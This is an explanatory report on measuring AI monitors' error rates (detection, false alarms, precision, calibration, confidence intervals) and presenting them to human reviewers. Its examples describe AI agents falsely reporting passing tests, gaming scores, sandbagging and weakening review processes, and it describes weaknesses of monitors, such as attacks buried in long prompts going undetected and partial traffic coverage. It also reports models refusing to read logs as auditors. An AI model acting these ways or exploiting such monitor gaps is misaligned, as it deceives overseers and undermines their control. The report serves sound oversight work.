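# Showing human reviewers how reliable an AI monitoring signal is

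## What a monitoring signal is and what its error rates mean

Organisations that run AI systems at scale cannot have people read everything those systems do, so software reads it first. An AI monitor is an automated system, often itself a learned model, that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activations and scores them for a particular problem, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an agent's false report about its own work. High-scoring cases go to a human reviewer, who decides what to do. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that automation does not remove this last step. In their example, a monitor flags a bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, and someone who knows the field still has to work out whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory. That reviewer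 may know little about the monitor beyond what a display shows, and a poor display can lead them to trust the monitor far too much or far too little.

### From score to decision

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and executes commands for a programmer. In one session the agent reports that all tests pass, although it never ran them. The monitor gives the transcript a score of 0.83. This triggers an alert because someone at the company has set the alert threshold at 0.70. A screen then shows a reviewer the alert and some of the monitor's output, which might include a coloured label, the score, or a line of explanation. The reviewer may or may not read the transcript before blocking the change, asking the programmer about it, or dismissing the alert.

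Applying a threshold discards information. If the threshold is 0.7, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 look the same to the reviewer unless the screen also shows the score, and a score of 0.69 does not appear at all.

Monitors can take different forms. The most familiar is a language model that reads transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) used a model with a written rubric to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. For each behaviour in each session, the model recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. It flagged severe "monitor evasion", where the agent weakened a review process without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the sessions from the public part of the collection.

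A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a problem from the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt and turns the average into a score. If the score is above the threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing its answer. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. They also combine well with monitors that need more compute. In one arrangement, the probe decides the cases with clearly high or low scores and passes the uncertain ones to a language model.

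Automated graders, which judge the results of evaluations, are on the same path but further from live traffic. To test their probes, Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite known attacks as innocent-looking narratives. Rewriting can make an attack harmless, so an "autorater" checked that the target model's response was harmful. If the autorater had wrongly judged harmless responses to be harmful, harmless prompts would have stayed among the attacks, and any that the probes correctly left unflagged would have been counted as misses.

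### Why "working" is not enough

A learned monitor can be working properly and still be wrong, at a rate that depends on the cases it is used on. This makes it different from a pressure gauge, whose reading an operator can take more or less at face value once they know the gauge is working.

With its threshold fixed, the simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts but 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code. A harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues also tried probes that look for the highest-scoring token or stretch of text, and these missed far fewer attacks. The averaging probe's false alarm rate also depended on the type of prompt. It wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary coding requests and 11% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity.

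The error rate also depends on the question the model is asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent, and compared a sample of its labels with labels that two experts had agreed on. The model matched the experts 96% of the time on whether the problem was resolved, but only 64% on how severe the damage was. The experts' own first labels for severity agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the model's error there is probably because severity is hard to judge.

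The contrast with conventional equipment holds for the sensor but much less for an alarm built on top of it. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes alarms in many industries as producing excessive false positives, and lists small fluctuations among the common causes of needless alarms. A sound sensor can pick up such fluctuations. But the problem does seem worse with AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that overseers of AI systems often have to interpret probabilistic signals that change over time, whereas older automation gave deterministic ones. A green light for "monitor running" gives reviewers of such signals only a small part of the information they need, and the rest concerns error rates.

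### The error rates

Suppose the company's monitor reads 10,000 sessions, of which 50 are bad. It detects 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Bad sessions | Good sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Four rates come straight out of these counts. They go by different names in different fields.

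| Rate | Formula | Here | Also called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (b) | bad cases / all cases | 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% | prevalence |
| Detection rate (d) | flagged bad cases / all bad cases | 45 / 50 = 90% | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| False alarm rate (f) | flagged good cases / all good cases | 199 / 9,950 = 2% | false positive rate |
| Precision | flagged bad cases / all flagged cases | 45 / 244 = 18% | positive predictive value |

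It is easy to hear "90% detection, 2% false alarms" and expect most alerts to be right. In fact more than four in five are wrong. The false alarm rate is a share of good sessions, and there are 199 good sessions for every bad one, so a small share of them swamps a large share of the bad ones. Written out in terms of the other three rates:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The same relation is simpler in odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad by d / f, which is 45 here, so odds of 1 to 199 become 45 to 199.

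Precision therefore depends on the mix of sessions as well as the monitor. If the same monitor, with the same detection and false alarm rates, runs on a stream in which 5% of sessions are bad, then 500 of every 10,000 sessions are bad, and the monitor flags 450 of them along with 190 good ones. Precision is now 450 / 640, or 70%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. To reach even 50% precision at the original base rate, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.45% without losing any detections.

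A higher base rate makes an alert more likely to be correct, but it also makes an unflagged session more likely to be bad. At a base rate of 0.5%, 5 of the 9,756 unflagged sessions are bad, or about one in 1,950. At 5%, 50 of the 9,360 unflagged sessions are bad, or one in 187.

Overall accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor sorts correctly, shows little of this. It is 98% in the first stream, where a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

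The share of flagged sessions is also not a measure of how many sessions are bad. The company's monitor flags 2.4% of sessions when 0.5% are bad, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 2% would flag about 2% of a collection with no bad sessions in it. A finding such as "severe misbehaviour in around 2% of sessions" therefore depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, Transluce had a second model argue for innocence on severe flags and then decide whether to remove them. Tang and colleagues also added a second pass. Their first pass produced 29,896 records of trouble between developers and agents, and a hand check of 100 showed, among other faults, that the model flagged departures from good practice even when the developer had not complained. The second pass tested each record against its evidence and kept only 53.9%. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining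 records and judged 93% of them genuine. That 93% is the precision after the second pass. The precision of the first pass must have been much lower, around half if the second pass removed few good records.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold, and it applies only where the score claims to be a probability. A monitor is calibrated if, for every score s,

share of bad cases among those scored s = s

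so that of the sessions it scores 80%, 80% are bad. This is a weaker virtue than it sounds. A monitor that gave every session a score of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated on the company's first stream and of no use to anyone. Calibration also travels badly, for the same reason as precision. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on the stream with 5% bad sessions, and the company moves it to the stream with 0.5%, everything else being equal. A score of 80% used to mean odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds have since fallen from 1 to 19 to 1 to 199, and of the sessions that score 80% only about 28% are now bad.

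All of these figures are estimates, and the 90% is a rather imprecise one because it is based on only 50 bad sessions. The figures also depend on someone being able to tell which sessions were bad, which isn't always possible, as the "close call" box on Transluce's rubric shows.

### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes an observer who must decide, on noisy evidence, whether something is there. It separates two things that a single error count runs together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems. Sensitivity, in their usage, is how well a person can detect errors. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. (This sensitivity is not the medical term in the table above, which is simply the detection rate.)

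The theory fits the monitor equally well. On the textbook assumption that the scores of good and bad sessions follow two normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves measures sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For the company's monitor d′ is about 3.3. Moving the threshold leaves that distance alone and changes only the bias. A lower threshold that caught 95% of bad sessions would raise the false alarm rate to about 4.5% and halve the precision, to between 9% and 10%. A higher one that caught 80% would bring false alarms down to 0.6% and lift precision to 39%. A better monitor pulls the curves apart. A different threshold only picks another point on the same trade-off.

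Gaube and colleagues base their account of monitoring on the same idea. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and accumulate evidence until it warrants intervening. The intervention changes the system, and they go back to watching. This works only if the right cues are available and people notice them and interpret them correctly. An alert is one such cue. A display can make alerts much easier to notice, but if it makes an 18% alert look like a 70% alert, it doesn't help people interpret them correctly.

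The monitor and the reviewer act as two detectors in a row. Suppose the reviewer confirms 80% of the correct alerts and mistakenly confirms 10% of the false ones. The company then acts on 36 bad sessions and about 20 good ones, so about 64% of the sessions it acts on are bad, compared with 18% of all those flagged. But the pair together catch only 72% of bad sessions, while the monitor alone flagged 90%, and even a skilled reviewer can't catch the 5 bad sessions that never produced an alert. The share of alerts a reviewer judges correctly can also mislead, because someone who dismissed all 244 alerts unread would be right 82% of the time but catch no bad sessions.

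### Compliance and reliance on silence

A reviewer responds to a monitor in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alert. Reliance on silence is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, and it leaves hardly any evidence.

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer drew this distinction after an experiment suggested it. In that experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production plant, with a warning indicator whose validity varied. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones throughout, especially when the warning was part of the same display as the information they were judging. A student with a simple two-state indicator has a very different task from a reviewer with a transcript, but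 the result gives some reason to doubt that people will learn how far to trust a monitor from practice alone. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) then made the two responses the basis of a general analysis of warning systems. Meyer called the second simply "reliance"; the longer name avoids confusion with the everyday sense of relying on a monitor in general.

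Both responses are behaviours, so an experimenter can measure them without asking participants about trust. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* shows how to do this in terms of signal detection. Participants first work unaided, which shows how much evidence they normally require before they act. They then work with an alarm system, and the experimenters compare that cut-off with the ones participants use after a red cue and after a green cue. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours the behavioural terms because the responses they describe can be measured directly, and warns that too much or too little of either response can have more than one psychological cause.

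An alert is right 18% of the time and silence is right 99.95% of the time, so the company's reviewer should treat them very differently. A single figure for how far to trust the monitor cannot describe both. The reliability of silence also creates a risk. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that research suggests people who oversee automation are more likely to grow complacent when it is highly reliable.

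Over-reliance is following the monitor when it is wrong, either by blocking a good session because of a false alert or by passing over a bad one because no alert came. Under-reliance is dismissing a correct alert. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) classifies such outcomes by the person's initial judgment, the AI system's advice and the person's final decision. If the person is initially right, the system is wrong and the final decision is wrong, the outcome is "detrimental over-reliance". If the person and the system are both right but the final decision is wrong, it is "detrimental under-reliance". This scheme requires an initial judgment, and a reviewer who opens a session only because an alert arrived has not made one, so a test of a display would have to collect that judgment deliberately.

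Trying to prevent one kind of error can cause the other. Reviewers who are warned that most alerts are false may start to dismiss the 45 that are correct. Some of this may happen without any warning, since operators tend to ignore systems with too many false alarms, although *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* also cites driving studies in which compliance stayed much the same as false alarms varied. In 10,000 sessions, the reviewer has 199 chances to accept a false alert, 45 to dismiss a correct one, and 5 to be misled by the absence of an alert. Those 5 are the hardest to learn from, because a reviewer who sees only alerts never finds out about them.

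## Measuring what can be claimed about a monitor

The example assumed that the company's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. A real company has to measure these rates before it can show them to reviewers, roughly in the following order. It first writes down which behaviour the monitor should catch. It then collects sessions and has people, or some method more reliable than the monitor, decide which of them contain that behaviour. It runs the monitor on those sessions with the prompt and threshold it will use in production, calculates an uncertainty interval for each rate, and records what kinds of session the test included. The resulting rates can look plausible even if the company made a mistake at one of these steps.

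### Defining the behaviour

In reward hacking, an agent games the measure of its success instead of doing the task. This definition is hard to apply when an agent gets a better score than its work deserves, because the agent may have cheated or simply made a mistake.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small environment in which gaming the score and honest failure are both common. The agent matches orders against delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. By design, the tools let it remove an order from the report or mark one complete without doing the work. In three scripted episodes with six orders each, the visible score is 100% and true progress is 50%. One agent recorded all six orders but got two quantities wrong and left out the evidence for another. The second did three orders and marked all six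 complete. The third did three and removed the rest from the report. The first agent failed honestly and the other two gamed the score, but a reviewer couldn't tell them apart from the numbers alone.

To label each episode, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions, checked for the two forbidden moves, undid their effect on the final state and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the exploit had worked. Kezendirane chose to count failed attempts at cheating as bad cases too, because a monitor's job is to flag the attempt. The labels describe only behaviour and don't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, so a company with such labels has no basis for a display that reads "deception detected".

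### Reference labels and their errors

In October 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR had started using language models to monitor its own evaluations and had no reliable labels to check them against. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found a behaviour of interest in 1,676 of them, mostly reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign, since nobody had noticed or induced such behaviour in them, and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

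Six per cent sounds tolerable, but it amounts to about 490 transcripts. If they contain the behaviour that a monitor looks for, a flawless monitor would flag them all and appear to have a false alarm rate of 6%. More generally, if a share e of the cases labelled good are really bad, then

measured false alarm rate = f × (1 − e) + d × e

where f and d are the true false alarm and detection rates. For the company's monitor, a label error of 6% would turn a false alarm rate of 2% into 7.3%. Even 1% would turn it into 2.9%. Label errors therefore do most damage when the true false alarm rate is very low, as it has to be for any monitor that looks for rare behaviour. METR avoided the problem by testing monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

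The formula assumes that errors in the labels are independent of the monitor's errors. If a similar model supplied the labels, the two may make the same mistakes, which makes the monitor look better than it is. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much models can agree with each other while disagreeing with people. Yorke had eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. For 191 of the questions, all eight chose the same topic but human coders had chosen a different one. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the measured accuracy of her main configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A company that drops "disputed" sessions from its test set inflates its monitor's measured accuracy in the same way.

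Some projects check their labels by hand or by comparing judges. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detectors for reward hacking in code, an annotator checked 305 cases and agreed with 97% of the labels. Among solutions the agent couldn't have produced by tampering with the tests, agreement was 100% for hard-coded answers and 92% for honest solutions that were wrong, so honest failures are hard for labellers to classify too. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, which makes the check slightly less independent. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often agents take them, compared language models as judges. An additional judge labelled 59.5% of runs as reward hacking, against an average of 57.1% for the two main judges, and it agreed with them on 96.4% and 93.5% of runs. Using a different judge therefore seems to change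 the result by a few percentage points, unless all three judges make the same errors, which this comparison couldn't detect.

### Measuring at the threshold in use

Research on monitors often reports the AUROC first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while reviewers see the alerts that one threshold produces.

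*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data from eleven public datasets on reward hacking and tested six off-the-shelf language models as detectors on 5,021 cases. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962. At a threshold of 0.5, the two leading models that covered all the data wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of clean cases, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano ranks cases less well, with an AUROC of 0.817, but it also gives higher scores overall, so the same threshold is not equally strict for every model.

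The same threshold can also send very different shares of outputs to review when one model is configured in different ways. In Yorke's test of eight configurations with similar accuracy, reviewing every output that scored below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to a human. The scores came from the probability the model gave to a particular token, and in configurations that reasoned first, the procedure could read that token before the model had reached its answer.

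METR instead fixes the false alarm rate and derives the threshold from it. In its monitorability experiments, agents tried to complete a hidden side task while doing another job, and METR set the threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. For one pairing, the threshold was 0.12. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a company that copies the 0.12 for a different agent won't know what false alarm rate it will get. Even with the same agent, a threshold that flags exactly 5% of one batch of good sessions will flag somewhat more or less of the next, so the company should choose the threshold on one batch and measure the rates on another.

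On MALT, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at a false alarm rate of 5%. METR concludes that such monitors can be useful where someone has time to review some false positives, but need to improve a lot where only very few are acceptable. In 10,000 sessions from the company's stream, these rates would produce about 498 false alerts and 40 to 45 correct ones, a precision of 7% to 8%. Among MALT's reviewed transcripts, 62% of which contain a labelled behaviour, a monitor with the same rates would have a precision above 96%. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not base rates, because it searched for suspicious keywords and anomalous scores and instructed models to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs.

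Newer models detect more, but this improves precision very little. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests with models including GPT-6 Astra. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. But even if a monitor caught all 50 of the company's bad sessions, the 498 false alerts would keep its precision at only 9%.

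### How much a small test can establish

A detection rate from a test is an estimate, and the usual way to express its uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The procedure behind such an interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share p observed in n cases, the Wilson interval is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

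with z = 1.96. If the monitor detects 45 of 50 bad sessions, p is 0.9, the centre is 0.871 and the half-width is 0.085. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98% and breaks down entirely at the extremes. For 50 detections out of 50 it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if a perfect score on a small test left no doubt. The Wilson interval for that result starts at 93%.

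So the company can't tell from 50 bad sessions whether its monitor misses 4% of bad sessions or 21%. With 450 detections out of 500, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 92%. But at a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample would need about 100,000 sessions to contain 500 bad ones, and someone would have to label them all. Testers therefore search for bad cases or create them, as METR did, and accept that these may differ from the ones in production.

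Good sessions are plentiful, and yet the false alarm rate is the harder of the two to pin down well enough. Suppose the monitor flags none of 300 good sessions. If the true false alarm rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰. The largest f that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the upper bound:

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 1%

The rule of three, a shortcut that puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after no errors in n cases, gives nearly the same answer. At a base rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 1% means a precision of 31%. So the test with no false alarms is compatible with a monitor whose alerts are wrong more than two times in three. To show that precision is at least 50%, the company would need about 660 good sessions without a false alarm, and to show 90% it would need about 6,000.

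Kezendirane's results come with such intervals, and some are very wide. Sixty episodes by an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. As a monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 exploits (39% to 84%) and flagged 1 of the 35 honest failures (1% to 15%). The same Llama model, used as a monitor, caught 13 exploits but also flagged 20 honest failures. With a different prompt, it caught 4 exploits and flagged no honest failures. Rewording the prompt mostly changed how the small monitor traded misses against false alarms.

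This small test gives good reason to believe that the Llama monitor, with the first of those prompts, confuses failure with cheating far more than Gemini does, since the interval around 20 of 35 is 41% to 72%. It provides much less evidence about how many exploits Gemini would catch. With the same prompt, Gemini caught every exploit that the Llama monitor caught and five more. If the two were equally good at catching exploits, all five differences would favor the same monitor about 6% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

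### Error bars on evaluation scores

An evaluation score is also a rate measured on a sample. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Evan Miller set out this approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions.

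The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by cluster, and on some popular tests he found that this more than tripled it. If every cluster has m questions and answers within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

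1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 100 passages, with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is then 5.5, so the test carries about as much information as 180 independent questions, and the margin grows from about 3 points to nearly 7.

Bad sessions come in clusters too. If the company's 50 came from ten projects, five from each, with the same correlation, they would give only as much information as about 17 independent sessions. The interval around 90% would then run from roughly 68% to 97%. METR's monitorability experiments combine six main tasks with nine side tasks, and three of the main tasks are levels of one password-extraction puzzle. METR names the small and uniform task set as an important limitation. It calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. To reflect clustering,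 each resample has to draw whole tasks rather than single runs.

Two more recommendations for evaluations also apply to monitors. Miller recommends comparing models question by question when they are given the same test, because this removes the variation due to question difficulty. The comparison of Gemini and Llama above does this. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in a position paper that the usual normal approximation understates uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Most tests of monitors contain fewer bad cases than that, so the Wilson interval is a sensible default.

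No number of extra questions removes grader error. If a grader catches a share d of the bad answers and wrongly marks a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad answers is

true share = (measured share − f) / (d − f)

If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and marks 30% of all answers as harmful, the true share is 25%. A larger test would only narrow the interval around 30%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of each of two behaviours in about 2% of 8,600 sessions, which gives a sampling interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. But if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions and caught 90% of severe ones, the true share for each behaviour would be about 1.1%.

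Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, even where they are no good for catching every instance. This is plausible for fairly common behaviour, but for rare behaviour, correcting the flag rate for the monitor's errors becomes very fragile. At a base rate of 0.5%, a monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms flags about 5.4% of sessions. An analyst who thought the false alarm rate was 5.5% would calculate a negative base rate.

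### Why agreement with employee reports is not a detection rate

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored its employees' use of coding agents. It said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, read 99.9% of the internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning, and that the more serious cases went to a human within 30 minutes. It also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they had not reported.

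This comparison covers only cases that an employee had already noticed and thought worth reporting, so it doesn't show that the monitor's detection rate is 100%. Suppose there were 200 bad sessions, 40 blatant and 160 subtle, and employees reported 20 of the blatant ones. If the monitor flagged all the blatant sessions and half of the subtle ones, its detection rate would be 60%. It would still have flagged everything that employees reported and 100 sessions that they didn't, as in OpenAI's statement.

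The number of reports matters too. Even if ten reports were a random sample of all bad sessions, flagging all ten would be consistent with a monitor that misses 26% of bad sessions. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every session would flag every session an employee reported.

The check is still worth doing, because OpenAI would have learned something important if the monitor had missed cases that employees could spot unaided. But passing is weak evidence, because the test is easy. A commenter on the announcement asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. A member of the monitoring team answered that current models' reasoning seemed very easy to monitor, so a model planning such an attack would probably reveal it. He or she added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority. To estimate a detection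 rate, the company needs bad cases that neither the monitor nor an alert employee selected. It can plant some before launch and, once the monitor is running, also read a random sample of unflagged sessions.

The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor reads. It doesn't measure how much of the bad behaviour in that traffic the monitor recognises, but coverage does limit how much it can detect. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 METR looked at the internal traffic of OpenAI's agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and estimated that the monitoring system could cover only 75% to 94% of it. This estimate and the 99.9% cover different traffic, so they don't show that coverage fell. If bad sessions are equally common in read and unread traffic, a monitor that detects 90% of the bad sessions it reads catches only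 68% of all bad sessions at 75% coverage, and 85% at 94%.

### Which cases the figures cover

An overall rate can hide kinds of session on which the monitor does badly. In RH-Detect, the four strongest detectors with complete coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long, multi-step tool use, one of which is MALT, than on the rest. Their detection rates on those two were 25 to 28 points lower. Coding agents work in many steps with tools, so a company that monitors them should care more about the lower figure. Quan and colleagues point out that task, length, format and labelling method all change together between the datasets, so this comparison can't show what causes the drop. They also left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, and the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed almost everything on very long inputs.

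*hacktrace* contains a similar gap within a single study. With one threshold for all cases and a 1% false alarm rate, one detector caught 92% of shortcuts overall but 71% of shortcuts in tasks where the agent could edit the tests.

Entirely new behaviour is harder still. Kezendirane held out one exploit that his prompts didn't name, in which the agent pads its report with extra orders to raise the share completed. Gemini flagged none of 5 scripted examples and none of 25 more. It usually described the extra work correctly but didn't label it as manipulation, even with a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The small Llama monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes. But its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the removal of required orders, so there is little reason to expect it to do as well elsewhere. A simple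 check with two rules caught all 14 known exploits in the earlier test, with one false alarm, but neither rule covered the padding.

The figures also depend on the set-up. When Quan and colleagues switched off the reasoning step, AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for one Qwen model and fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for another. When Kezendirane gave the Llama monitor extra evidence that pointed almost directly at the answer, its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 out of 35. Hall and Thompson could not test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors because both models refused to read the logs. If a monitor in production refuses some sessions, the company has to count the bad ones among them as misses or state that its detection rate excludes them.

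The record of a test should give the monitor's model and prompt, what the monitor had access to, the threshold, the date, where the good and bad cases came from, and which cases the testers excluded. Without these details, nobody can judge whether a figure applies to the sessions a reviewer is checking.

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic's own material reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays with a precision of 12%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

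Part of the gap probably arose because Epic had developed the model with a different criterion for sepsis from the one the Michigan team used. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and in doing so conceded that its published figures did not guarantee how the model would perform at any particular hospital. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before clinical use.

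## Stating the monitor's track record

A monitor's track record is its measured performance over many cases, and it includes several figures that are easy to confuse. The AUROC that Epic published for its sepsis model did not hold up in Michigan, but even if it had, it would have been little help to doctors or managers. A doctor responding to an alert needed the precision, and a manager wondering whether staff could stop looking for sepsis themselves needed the number of missed cases.

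### Which figure to show to whom

For the company's monitor, the figures look like this:

| Question | Figure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this alert correct? | Precision | 45 of 244 alerts |
| Is this unflagged session bad? | Share of bad sessions among the unflagged | 5 of 9,756 |
| How much gets past the monitor? | Missed cases | 5 of 50 bad sessions |
| How much reading will this take? | Number of alerts | 244 per 10,000 sessions |

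"The monitor is 90% accurate" could refer to its detection rate, which is 90%. Taken literally, it would mean overall accuracy, which is 98%. A reviewer looking at an alert may well take it to mean precision, which is 18%.

The two figures for what the monitor misses are both true but give opposite impressions. A manager will probably find it more reassuring to hear that only one unflagged session in 1,950 is bad than that the monitor misses a tenth of all bad sessions. The number of missed sessions is the better guide for deciding whether to drop other safeguards, because the manager can multiply it by the damage each missed session might do. Five missed sessions per 10,000 may be fine if the worst outcome is a broken build, but not if an agent could delete a customer's database.

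### Mistaking the detection rate for precision

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of the kind a reviewer faces. In one version of the best-known problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The student has to say how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. Another version states the same information as counts. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%.

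Such counts are called natural frequencies. They are whole numbers from a single group of cases and already include the base rate. The two versions contain the same information, but the counts require much less calculation. Across the 15 problems, students solved 16% of the probability versions and 46% of the versions with counts. An answer was marked right only if the number was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method.

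Of 433 answers to the probability versions, 69 were right. In another 67, the student gave the detection rate itself, and in 32 more, a figure within five points of it. This was the most common mistake the researchers could identify in that format, and more students made it than used the correct method. With counts, students made the same mistake in 55 of 445 answers. A reviewer who made it with the company's monitor would answer 90% instead of 18%.

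Percentages that describe groups, such as "2% of good sessions", are not natural frequencies. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second experiment, 15 students got 66 of 540 solutions right with single-case probabilities and 60 of 540 with percentages of this kind. Both formats require the same multiplication.

The first experiment also included shorter versions that gave only the number of women who test positive and the number who both have cancer and test positive. Students solved 50% of these when the numbers were counts. They couldn't mistakenly answer with the detection rate, since it wasn't shown, but in 97 of 446 answers they divided by the wrong total and gave 8 out of 1,000 instead of 8 out of 103. The same mistake with the company's monitor would be "45 of 10,000". An alert screen should therefore leave out the detection rate and show "45 of 244 alerts" with no other total nearby.

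### How much error counts leave

McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* and confirmed that counts help on average. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports the averages from this meta-analysis as 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with counts. Taken at face value, these figures mean that counts multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than seven, though about three people in four still answer incorrectly with counts.

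Professionals often do better than this, but not reliably. Counts raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 39% among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, and from 7% to 45% among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Practising physicians got 46% right with counts in a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

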